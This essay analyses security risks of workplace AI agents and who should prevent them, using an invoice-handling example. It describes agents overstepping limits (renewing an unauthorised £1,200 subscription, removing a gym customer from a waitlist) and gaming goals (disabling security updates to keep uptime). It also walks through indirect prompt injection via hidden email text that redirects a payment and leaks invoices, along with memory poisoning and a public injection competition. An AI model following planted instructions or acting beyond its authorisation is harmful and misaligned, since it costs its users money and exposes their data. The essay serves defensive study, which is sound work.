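# Security safeguards for workplace AI agents and the division of responsibility between vendors and adopters

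## How a workplace agent is built and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, often for many rounds without anyone intervening. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and process invoices, so they give them access to the systems their own staff use.

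That access creates two risks. An outsider can plant instructions in something the agent reads and get the agent to follow them, an attack called prompt injection. The agent can also take a harmful or unauthorised step that no attacker prompted, known as an unintended action. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from the US standards agency, lists both among the new risks of putting a machine-learning model inside an agent.

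People disagree about whether the vendor or the adopter should prevent these failures. The vendor is the company that builds or sells the agent, and the adopter is the organisation that uses it. Official texts often call the adopter a deployer or an operator. Any answer has to start from who controls each part of the agent, and usually several companies control different parts.

### The parts and their suppliers

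A mid-sized wholesaler might use an AI accounts assistant to read emails from suppliers, look up purchase orders, send replies and schedule payments. The wholesaler buys the assistant from a software vendor, which has built it around a language model rented from another company, the model developer. Software called the harness passes the model its instructions and data and carries out its tool calls.

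| Part | What it does | In the accounts assistant | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including requests to use a tool | A general-purpose language model | Model developer |
| Harness | Feeds the model and carries out its tool calls | The vendor's invoice-handling software | Vendor; sometimes the adopter |
| Tools | Connect the agent to other systems | Mailbox, purchase-order database, payment system | Tool providers, the vendor, the adopter's IT staff |
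| Memory | Keeps information from one task to the next | Notes on each supplier's terms and past invoices | Vendor supplies the store; its contents come from whatever the agent has handled |
| Credentials | Show other systems that the agent may connect | A mailbox login and a payment key | Adopter |
| Execution environment | Runs the software and sets which files and networks it can reach | The vendor's cloud service | Vendor or adopter, depending on who hosts |

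The harness can matter as much as the model, though public discussion tends to treat the model as the whole product. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) cites a coding test on which the older model GPT-3.5 scored 48.1% by itself and 95.1% when developers ran it in a repeating agent loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) notes that attackers can still exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or a tool with too many permissions. This engineering point is sound, although Anthropic sells models and so has some interest in spreading the responsibility to others.

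An agent's tools often come from several suppliers, and its protections do not always cover all of them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some tools ship with Codex, some come from OpenAI's model service, and users add others, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside software and data. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. The sandbox does not cover tools that users add through MCP, so those tools have to enforce their own limits. An adopter who knows only that the product has a sandbox could easily miss this gap.

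The division of responsibility also depends on who hosts the agent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes two arrangements. If the adopter runs the agent on its own infrastructure, it manages the environment, credentials and access controls, while the provider runs the model and processes any data the agent sends to it. If a provider runs the platform, that provider maintains the infrastructure and keeps customers' data separate, but the adopter still decides who may use the agent, what the agent may access and which steps need approval. Some deployments combine the two, so a single task crosses from one company's systems into the other's and back.

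Employees also control a part. They write the requests, and in many products they can switch tools on or choose which actions need their approval. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, includes users among the responsible parties in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), along with model developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses, and the outside sites an agent deals with. The list of parties is still growing. In May, Singapore's regulator, IMDA, revised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to separate companies that provide agent platforms from those that build applications on them.

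IMDA also distinguishes between an agent's action-space and its autonomy, which helps in judging how much harm the agent could do. Action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do. Permission to read a database, for example, gives it much less power than permission to change one. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach its goal. The wholesaler has given its accounts assistant a lot of both. The assistant can read the whole accounts mailbox, look up any purchase order, email anyone, and schedule any payment up to £5,000 without a person's approval.

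### One invoice from start to finish

On an ordinary morning a clerk asks the assistant to process the day's supplier invoices. The harness assembles a prompt, one long text that holds the vendor's standing instructions, the wholesaler's own rules, descriptions of the available tools and the clerk's request. The model service turns this text into tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model produces more tokens in response. As Bolin explains, the response is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. The morning's work then runs like this:

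1. The model requests the new messages. The harness fetches them with the mailbox login and adds their text to the end of the prompt. One comes from a packaging supplier, with an invoice for £2,340 against order 1182.
2. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which requests the record for order 1182. The database returns 600 cartons, delivered, at £2,340.
3. The figures match, so the model requests a payment of £2,340 to the supplier's account. The payment system checks the key and the £5,000 limit and schedules the payment.
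4. The model requests a reply to the supplier giving the payment date, and the harness sends it.
5. The model writes a short summary for the clerk. With no further tool call to carry out, the loop ends.

The model only writes text. The harness turns that text into action, using credentials that the wholesaler issued. The payment system receives a valid key and an amount under the limit, but no information about why the request was made. The prompt grows with every round because the harness sends the model everything so far plus the latest result. By the second step, an outsider's words are in the same text as the vendor's rules and the clerk's request.

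### An instruction in a supplier's email

Now suppose the packaging supplier's email has an extra paragraph in white letters on a white background, written like an internal note from the wholesaler's finance team. According to the note, the supplier has changed banks, and the assistant should pay this invoice to the new account and attach the last ten invoices from other suppliers to its reply. The clerk never sees the paragraph, but the harness takes the email's text without its formatting and adds the paragraph to the prompt with everything else.

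If the model follows the note, the rest of the task proceeds as before. The harness schedules a payment of £2,340 to the attacker's account and emails out ten confidential invoices, and the clerk may well get a summary that looks routine. The attacker needed only an email address to write to, without a password or any access to the wholesaler's systems.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants the instruction in material that the agent reads while working. In direct prompt injection, the person using the agent types the hostile instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber security agencies, gives an example that fits the direct kind. A malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete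 the logs, so it does. For a company that trusts its own staff, indirect injection is the bigger worry, because anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can attempt it.

The idea is only a few years old. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining the term prompt injection for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something embarrassing or forbidden. Early demonstrations used direct injection. Perez and colleagues showed that users could hijack applications running on the model GPT-3 or get them to reveal their hidden instructions.

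In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks by someone other than the user. They planted instructions in material that an application was likely to retrieve, and showed the attack working on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they had built around GPT-4. Bing Chat could read whatever web page the user had open, and it responded to text on the page that the user could not see. They also identified email as a delivery route, when AI email assistants were just arriving. They warned that an assistant that both reads and sends mail could pass a planted instruction on to other people's assistants, much as a computer worm spreads.

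Memory can make the damage last. If the accounts assistant saves the false bank details for the supplier in its notes, next month's payment also goes to the attacker, without a second email. The Frontier Model Forum treats this as a separate type of attack, called memory poisoning, and considers it hard to detect.

### Why no patch settles it

Programmers have already solved a similar problem. Many websites build database commands out of what visitors type. On a carelessly written site, a visitor who types a fragment of database language into the name field can get the database to run it. This attack is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language used for the commands. Parameterised queries prevent it by giving the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

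That cure cannot be applied to a language model. David C explains the difference in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine executes commands and stores or looks up data, and it processes the two differently. A model only predicts the next token in a sequence, so it processes the vendor's rule about bank details and the attacker's note about bank details in the same way.

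Model developers try to add a boundary by labeling the text a model receives. In the system Bolin describes, each item in the opening prompt has a role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, then assistant. Other material can be labeled as tool output. But a model has to learn in training to take these labels into account, and it may learn to rely on something else instead.

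*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that a model can identify the role of a piece of text by its writing style, with the role labels having little effect. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from a model's internal activity which role the model was assigning to each piece of text. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening that included stretches of the model's own reasoning. On average, the probe gave those stretches an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when the labels were removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as user text.

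The gardening test used one small OpenAI model, though checks on other models gave similar results. Ye and colleagues also found the effect in agents' behavior. In 1,000 attempts to get agents to send out secret data, the attack worked 2% of the time where the probes showed the least confusion about roles, and 70% of the time where they showed the most. So if a paragraph in a supplier's email sounds like the clerk, an agent can treat it as having some of the clerk's authority.

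Prompt injection is therefore poorly suited to the usual routine in which someone reports a bug, the vendor patches it and customers install the update. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found such attacks by mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data got out. But the models could still follow planted instructions, so the next product with an open route was vulnerable too.

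David C suspects that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection. This is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof. Training does make models harder to mislead, but how much harder has to be measured.

### The lethal trifecta and the confused deputy

Whether a misled agent does serious damage depends largely on what it can reach. Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a combination of three capabilities that lets an attacker steal data:

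- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

The last of these also covers an agent that can load an image from a web address or show the user a link to click, because the address itself can contain the leaked data.

The accounts assistant has all three because its job requires them. The mailbox and purchase orders are private, the supplier emails are untrusted, and the replies go outside the company. Employees can also create this combination without realizing it, by connecting one tool that reads private files and another that fetches web pages. The vendor of the harness could at least warn people who mix tools this way, so Willison's view that vendors can do nothing to protect them is probably too strong.

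The trifecta is a test for data theft, however, and an agent can fail in other ways without meeting it. The accounts assistant needs only untrusted content and a payment tool to lose £2,340, so an adopter that blocked outgoing email would still be exposed to the fraudulent payment.

This kind of payment fraud fits an older idea in computer security, the confused deputy, which is a trusted program that someone with less access misuses. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* takes the name from an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time in the 1970s. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write files in its own directory to keep usage statistics. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but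 the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could not blame the compiler's code, which was correct when it was written and became wrong when Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. The program then had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to keep them separate.

The accounts assistant is in much the same position. It acts for the clerk, holds the wholesaler's credentials, and reads text from suppliers, who should have no say over payments. The vendor could argue, along Hardy's lines, that its software was fine until the wholesaler gave it a payment key. The wholesaler could answer that a vendor selling an invoice agent knows what the agent will read and what it will pay.

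Hardy's remedy eliminated the confusion by having each user give the compiler a specific permission for a specific file. David C, however, regards language models as "inherently confusable", so a designer has to assume confusion will occur and limit the harm it can do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs show what looks like normal activity by a trusted agent, which delays discovery.

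### A payment nobody authorised

The accounts assistant can also lose the wholesaler money without any attacker. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that tries to renew an expiring document-signing subscription so that the invoices can go through. At the wholesaler, the clerk might ask the assistant to clear the week's backlog. One invoice needs a signed delivery note from an online signing service, and the wholesaler's subscription runs out that day. The model requests a payment of £1,200 for another year. The payment system accepts it because the signing service is an existing supplier and the amount is under £5,000. The assistant fetches the delivery note, pays the invoice and reports that the backlog is cleared.

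The wholesaler now has a year's contract that nobody there decided to sign. In OpenAI's comparison, an employee would have recognised a new commitment and asked a manager, while an ordinary program would have stopped because a renewal was outside its rules. The agent is flexible enough to find a way round the obstacle, which is a large part of why companies buy agents, but it may not detect that this workaround needed someone's permission.

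In an example from Anthropic, its model Claude is filing travel expenses when it runs into a hotel charge over the company's nightly limit. Claude might then pause and ask whether to look up the expense policy before trying again. Anthropic trains Claude to pause like this, but it also says that getting agents to pursue their users' actual goals is one of the harder unsolved problems in the field.

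In one common form of the failure, which engineers call specification gaming, the agent meets its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which switches off security updates because they require a restart. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report of a real case, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list.

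In the wholesaler's case, a filter that scans incoming text for planted instructions would have found nothing, because all the text the assistant read was genuine. The payment system also had no basis for rejecting the payment. It could check the key, the payee and the amount, but had no record of what the clerk's request was supposed to cover.

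## Three views of who should secure a workplace agent

The wholesaler lost money on a signing subscription that nobody there decided to renew and a £2,340 payment to an attacker that nobody there approved. Writers on agent security disagree about who should have prevented those losses. Some put the duty first on vendors, because the weakness is in the product. Others put it first on adopters, because they choose what the agent can access. Several governments' cyber security agencies are more cautious and advise keeping agents away from risky work until better safeguards exist.

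The three views overlap. Nearly everyone wants both vendors and adopters to help secure agents, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has signed leading statements of two of the three.

### Vendors first

The case for starting with vendors predates AI agents. In April 2023 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies abroad published a guide for software manufacturers on making products "secure by design". In the October 2023 update, which appears in Australia as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Overview*, the agencies place responsibility "upstream, with the manufacturers", where they think it will do most to prevent break-ins. Customers can only keep installing patches until the manufacturer removes the root cause of a flaw. The agencies also want the most important protections on by default at no extra charge, like seatbelts in a new car, because customers'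 IT staff are often too busy to work out safe settings.

CISA has also objected to making security depend on whether a customer can afford extra products or follow a complex hardening guide. The US national cybersecurity strategy, quoted in Security MEA's *Secure by Design*, called for shifting the burden from small businesses and local governments to the organisations "most capable and best positioned to reduce risks for all of us". Two CISA officials, Lai and Spring, extended the argument to AI in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They wrote that AI is a type of software, so it too should be safe to use with little or no configuration.

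Agents arguably make this case stronger. The wholesaler cannot see how the developer trained the model and could not retrain it if it found a fault. The legal scholar Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that AI systems are so opaque and complex that hardly anyone except the developer can find or fix their defects. Developers can also spread the cost of safety across all their customers through their prices. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* adds that a single design change by a company spares every user the effort of being constantly careful.

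Some complaints concern the software around the model. In *NIST RFI Response*, filed for the Future of Life Institute, a research and policy group, Mallah (2026) criticises agent frameworks for collecting broad credentials that never expire. Anyone who takes over such an agent also takes over every account it can log in to. Mallah calls this "a basic design failure, not a convenience tradeoff", and wants suppliers to disclose every component of an agent, including the model, tools and outside services, so that buyers can assess the whole product. But Mallah also holds adopters responsible, and wants US authorities to make clear that developers, deployers and users can all be liable for harm.

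Sunil Agrawal, the security chief at Glean, which sells workplace agents, largely agrees. He argues in teiss' *Securing AI agents* that customers should set policy but should not have to assemble the basic protections for every product they buy. He wants vendors to supply automatic protection for sensitive data, permissions that are enforced while the agent is running, and a record of what the agent read and did. A company that sells such features could gain from this argument, though it would also take on more of the work.

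The main difficulty is that vendors may be unable to make the repair. The secure-by-design agencies recommend parameterised queries, among other techniques, but language models have no equivalent. Attackers can also adapt to whatever repairs vendors do make. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* is much less confident about design changes against malice than about changes against mistakes, because an intelligent adversary can study the finished design and respond to it. That argument concerns malicious users, who could stop misusing the product. The wholesaler cannot stop the misuse itself, because the attacker is an outsider, but an outsider who writes to its mailbox can adapt in the same way.

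NIST's call for evidence on agent security drew a similar response. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents widely agreed established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

Vendors-first writers can reply that their proposals do not depend on a perfect model. None of Agrawal's three duties requires the model to recognise a planted instruction, and Mallah wants the main protection to come from controls outside the model. Even if models remain easy to mislead, a vendor could ship the accounts assistant with payments switched off, or with credentials that expire after each task. The vendors-first view is harder to apply to limits that depend on a customer's business, because the vendor does not know, for example, which of the wholesaler's staff may sign a contract.

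### Adopters first

OpenAI's guide for security managers instead puts the emphasis on the adopter, stating that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". OpenAI reasons that a login or payment key lets an agent into a system but does not establish which actions the organisation has authorised there. Only the organisation can decide that, so it should set those limits and enforce them with controls that still work when the agent is wrong.

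In the guide, an agent's effective blast radius is the harm it could still do after all the controls have worked. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious thing it can finish before someone or something else has to make a decision. The wholesaler has capped each of the accounts assistant's payments at £5,000 but hasn't limited their number, so the maximum is more than £5,000 because the assistant could make several payments before anyone noticed. If the wholesaler required a person to approve every payment to a new bank account, the attacker's £2,340 payment would be held for approval even if the model were completely fooled.

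OpenAI leaves most of this work to the adopter when an agent is enterprise-managed, meaning the adopter runs it, and less when it is platform-managed. On a platform-managed agent, both sides are still responsible for credentials. A vendor that stores them must protect them, and the adopter must restrict and check the access they give. If a thief stole the wholesaler's payment key from the vendor's cloud, the vendor would have failed in its duty. The wholesaler would have failed in its own if the key allowed larger payments than the job needed. In a mixed arrangement, the adopter remains responsible for any connector it runs, even when the vendor's agent uses it.

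The Frontier Model Forum spreads the duties more widely, though it too ties the possible damage to the permissions that users grant.

| Actor | What the Forum expects |
|---|---|
| Model developers | Anticipate how others will deploy the model, help them build safeguards, and keep working on defences against prompt injection and memory poisoning |
| Deployers | Use sandboxes and least privilege (only the access the present task needs), check inputs and outputs, watch for odd behaviour, and keep logs where appropriate |
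| Tool and harness providers | No specific duty in the list |
| Outside sites, such as merchants | Possibly detect how much authority a visiting agent has |
| Users | Choose what to use agents for, and grant or withdraw permissions |

The gap in the third row matters because the harness turned the attacker's paragraph into a payment. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum describes the harness as a natural place for monitoring and enforcement, so it could easily have given the supplier a duty there. The list is also hard to apply to a company like the wholesaler, which deploys the assistant to its clerks but is also the vendor's user. Both documents come from the model developers' side of the market, which has an obvious interest in how much of the work falls to customers.

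An adopter can object that it controls much less than this suggests. OpenAI says that some of an agent's infrastructure may be opaque to the customer. The wholesaler can apply a limit only where the product has a setting for it, and a company with one IT manager will probably accept whatever settings the vendor chose. Herbosch would therefore hold users more accountable when they are better able to make an informed decision about deployment. A doctor who relies on an AI tool despite knowing its error rate should be more accountable for the result than a buyer who could not have understood the risk.

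Those who put adopters first reply that a business can cap payments without understanding language models. A finance manager knows what a £5,000 loss would mean and can ask the bank to enforce a limit. Buyers can also demand evidence from vendors and take their business elsewhere, which the secure-by-design agencies encourage under the name "secure by demand". This works best for large customers. A small wholesaler cannot negotiate much, but it can still refuse to hand over the payment key.

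### How far the cloud comparison goes

Many people in the industry hope to divide responsibility for securing agents the way cloud computing did. When companies began moving their systems onto rented computers, it was unclear whether the provider or the customer was responsible for a breach. The shared responsibility model resolved this. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) explains the model as a split between security *of* the cloud and security *in* the cloud. The provider secures the hardware and the software that divides it among customers, while customers secure their own data, user accounts, settings and applications.

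The customer's share of responsibility for security depends on the service. It is largest when the customer rents bare computing capacity and smallest when it subscribes to a finished application. OpenAI's two deployment models follow the same pattern. In May, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) extended earlier shared-responsibility frameworks to AI systems.

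The comparison is useful to the extent that it makes companies write down who does what. But the cloud boundary works because a provider's storage server behaves the same way whatever its customers keep on it, whereas a customer's data can change what a vendor's agent does. The hidden note reached the model through the wholesaler's mailbox, exploited a weakness in the model, and caused money to be taken with the wholesaler's key. Each company could show that its own part had worked as specified. Agrawal makes the related point that the older arrangement, in which customers bought a platform and configured the controls themselves, suited software that was predictable and easier to constrain.

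More parties can also dispute who is responsible. In the Coalition for Secure AI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) starts from a framework that spreads 247 control objectives across five roles, from the cloud provider to the AI customer. A large bank has the staff to work through that list, but the wholesaler probably does not and would need its vendor to turn it into a few decisions the wholesaler can make.

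### Restraint first

CISA asked manufacturers in 2023 to take on more of the burden, and in May 2026 it joined five other agencies in giving adopters blunter advice. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering alternatives to an agent, including dropping a repetitive task that has little value.

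They argue this partly because agents have more parts that can fail. An agent inherits the weaknesses of its language model, and every tool and data source gives an attacker another way in. Because the parts depend on one another, a small fault in one can spread to the rest. When several agents share a job such as approving payments, their logs may not show which one caused an error.

The agencies also worry that nobody can yet check the safeguards well enough. Small differences in wording can change the results of current tests, which cover only some of the conditions in which agents work. Models may also behave differently during an evaluation. The agencies think such gaps can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Standards and security tools are also immature. Until they improve, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment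 ahead of efficiency.

The restraint view differs most from the adopters-first view on whether testing can make a risky task acceptable. OpenAI assumes that a careful organisation can make such a task acceptable by limiting the agent and testing the limits. The agencies are less sure that the tests mean much. Like the agencies, Mallah's filing starts from the position that people should treat advanced agents as untrusted until someone has verified them, but it proposes matching the assessment to each system's autonomy, authority and possible impact.

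Under the agencies' advice, the wholesaler might let its assistant compare invoices with purchase orders and flag mismatches, while a clerk makes the payments. Even that is debatable, because the invoices contain confidential prices. The agencies leave organisations to judge which actions are low-risk by considering an action's likely impact, how probable the harm is and whether anyone could undo it.

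One objection is that companies have already gone much further. The agencies' introduction describes agents operating across critical infrastructure and defence and supporting mission-critical work. *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* (Srinivasan and Rao, 2026) says that most enterprises have AI in production and that security guidance has not caught up. Advice not to start with a payments agent is little help to a manager who has inherited one. Restraint can also backfire. OpenAI warns that controls that get in the way of legitimate work may push people towards less governed tools. A clerk who loses the assistant, for example, might well start pasting invoices into a personal chatbot account.

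Supporters of restraint can answer that widespread use doesn't show that agents are safe. Srinivasan and Rao describe an agent integration that gave an attacker access to more than 700 Salesforce customer environments for ten days without setting off an alert. Instead of a ban, the agencies recommend that organisations start with clearly defined low-risk tasks and widen an agent's access in stages. They also call for human approval of high-impact actions, presumably because they expect some organisations to give agents riskier tasks than advised.

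This seems a sensible rule for new deployments, but it has no clear end, because the agencies set no test for when standards will be mature enough for organisations to stop following it. They also do not estimate what organisations would lose by waiting.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Vendors-first and adopters-first writers share a principle that underlies much of their disagreement. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, argued that, for the sake of economic efficiency, the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever "can most cheaply avoid" it. Lawyers and economists call this party the least-cost avoider. The aim is to minimise the sum of the harm that accidents cause and the money people spend preventing them. Calabresi and Melamed thought the distribution of wealth and other questions of justice mattered too.

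Herbosch applies the test and mostly assigns responsibility to the developer. The Cato Institute's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* assigns it to the customer, because a brokerage that uses a general-purpose model has a compliance team and knows securities law far better than the model's developer. These conclusions are compatible because Herbosch mainly considers defects in the product, while the Cato Institute mainly considers rules that govern the customer's industry.

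The cheaper preventer can also vary by risk within a single product. Suppose, with invented figures, that the accounts assistant has 1,000 customers. The vendor could spend £50,000 on a filter that removes invisible text from emails before they reach the model. Without it, each customer might spend £200 a year having someone inspect suspicious messages, or £200,000 in total, so the vendor is the cheaper preventer. For the unwanted subscription, the customers are the cheaper preventers, because the vendor would have to learn who may sign contracts at 1,000 different companies, and each company already knows.

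| What goes wrong | A cheap way to prevent it | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| An email hides instructions in white text | Remove text that a human reader could not see | Vendor |
| The assistant pays £2,340 into a new bank account | Hold the payment until someone phones the supplier on a known number | Adopter |
| The assistant saves false bank details for next month | Stop incoming emails from changing saved payment details | Vendor |
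| The assistant renews a subscription for £1,200 | Require approval for payments without a purchase order | Adopter sets the rule; vendor or payment provider makes it enforceable |

The first two rows concern the same attack. The filter would be worth having, but an attacker could evade it by writing the instruction in ordinary black text, so the wholesaler would still need the phone call. Naming only one party as responsible for prompt injection is therefore likely to leave out an easy precaution.

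The last row needs both companies. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, set out the difference using a standard model of accidents. If the vendor spends *x* on prevention, the adopter spends *y*, and *L*(*x*, *y*) is the expected loss that remains, then the total cost to society is

*x* + *y* + *L*(*x*, *y*).

Sometimes one side's precautions make the other's less useful. In the extreme case, either side could prevent the accident alone, and only the one that can do it more cheaply should act. The least-cost-avoider test fits this case. In other cases, each side's precautions make the other's more useful. An approval feature does nothing until the wholesaler decides which payments need approval, and the wholesaler's policy does nothing if the product can't apply it. In such cases, both sides usually have to spend something to reach the lowest total cost.

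Even where one side could secure the agent alone, the test can fail if neither knows which side could do so at lower cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that each party then has a reason to hold back, because it pays the full cost of its precautions while they also reduce the other's expected liability. The vendor hopes the wholesaler has capped the payments, while the wholesaler hopes the vendor has hardened the model, so both do too little. Regulation works better in their model because a fine for missing a required precaution applies whether or not an accident follows. However, they assume an ideal regulator and leave aside problems such as industry influence. Their typical accident also involves people who had no chance to make an agreement beforehand, whereas a vendor and an adopter could write the duties into their contract.

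Calabresi and Melamed's fallback for uncertain cases was to put the cost on whoever can most easily get the cheapest preventer to act. For the accounts assistant, that may well be the vendor, which has contracts with both the model developer and the wholesaler. The vendor could pay for a more robust model and refuse to switch on payments until the wholesaler has set a limit. But a small vendor would have little influence over a large model developer, so the argument is stronger where the wholesaler is the one who needs to act.

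A liability rule also has to address harm that is not prevented. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes considering each party's resources for remedying harm as well as its ability to prevent it. The party that can prevent harm at the lowest cost might be a start-up that could not repay its customers' losses.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, such as whether model developers can train models to resist planted instructions. If they can get the failure rate low enough, and keep it low against attackers who adapt, the training would protect every customer and the vendors-first case would be very strong. Otherwise, vendors still owe their customers safe defaults, but nobody should let the safety of a payment depend on the model's judgement.

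That would make limits outside the model more important. OpenAI's position depends on these limits holding when the agent is misled, while still letting it do its job. An accounts assistant that cannot read suppliers' emails is safe from notes hidden in them, but it is also much less useful. The agencies' advice to keep to low-risk tasks is too cautious if good limits exist for most kinds of work, but about right if they exist only for simple tasks.

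Even good limits help only if organisations use them. The adopters-first view looks much stronger if organisations routinely narrow their agents' permissions and check the logs. If they click through the setup and leave everything on, the defaults, which vendors choose, would matter more than guidance.

Finally, the incentives depend on who bears the loss. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) model agents that operate their users' accounts on digital platforms, and find that an agent's provider invests too little in safety when some of the harm falls on other people. They propose certification, under which a platform may not turn away an agent merely for being automated if the agent meets requirements that others can check. The result is theoretical, with illustrative simulations, so it cannot establish how large the problem is among real vendors. But the same problem arises if the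 wholesaler has to absorb the £2,340 itself, because the vendor's main reason to pay for a safer assistant is then the fear of losing a customer.

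## Whether vendors can make models resist planted instructions

Since 2025, developers have made real progress in training models to ignore planted instructions, such as the hidden note about new bank details. Some attacks still succeed, so a company that takes email from strangers has to consider how often attackers can try.

### How the defences work

Developers train a model to rank its sources of instruction. They write examples in which a lower-ranked text contradicts a higher-ranked one, such as a supplier's email that contradicts the vendor's rules, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked text. After enough examples, the model should treat an email as information about what the sender wants, not as an order. But the accounts assistant has to act on much of what suppliers write. "Please quote order 1182 and pay by the 30th" is also an instruction from an outsider, and the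 clerk wants the assistant to follow it.

People can only write so many examples, so developers also train models against simulated attackers, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red. In this kind of training, an attacking model writes planted instructions, and the training process rewards the model being trained for finishing its task without following them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, describes the aim as resisting malicious instructions while still completing legitimate work. Both are necessary, because a model that ignored every email would pass any test of resistance but couldn't do work that depends on reading email.

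The harness can help by marking untrusted text. For example, it might put a special character between the words of a supplier's email to show the model where the outsider's text begins and ends. It might also repeat the clerk's request after the email. Neither method requires retraining, so the assistant's vendor can use both with a rented model. But marking works only if the marks change how the model treats the text, and Ye and colleagues' finding that role labels had little effect is a reason to doubt that they will.

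Vendors can also use a classifier, a second and usually smaller model, to estimate whether an email contains planted instructions before the main model reads it, or whether a proposed reply or tool call looks like the result of an attack. Someone has to decide how readily the classifier flags text. If it wrongly flags 1% of genuine emails and the wholesaler receives 200 a day, staff would have about 40 false alarms to review each month. With perhaps no real attacks among them, staff might well start approving everything. Attackers can also try to get past the classifier.

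Training can also make a model mistake other things for attacks. Bao (2026) writes in a Chinese-language report for the news site Wallstreetcn that OpenAI's GPT-6 models sometimes mistook obstacles in a safety test for prompt injections. An accounts assistant with the same fault might treat a real warning from the finance team as an attack.

The company that sold the wholesaler its assistant cannot retrain a rented model, but it can add marks and classifiers. It can also choose which developer's model to rent, and that choice makes a large difference.

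### A public test of 13 models

In March 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, published the results of a public competition in indirect prompt injection, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute helped design. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded.

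In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task when it read something the participant had partly written. The agent had business tools such as a mailbox in eighteen scenarios, worked on software in fifteen, and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in eight. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant controls part of a marketing email. The attack succeeds if the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

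Most attacks also had to stay hidden to count as successful. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an automated judge assessed whether the agent's final reply revealed the attack. The organisers applied both checks in 32 scenarios, only the action check in seven, and only the reply check in two. The concealment requirement is realistic because people seldom read an agent's full log, but it lowers the headline success rates because an attack that worked but was revealed in the reply usually counted as a failure.

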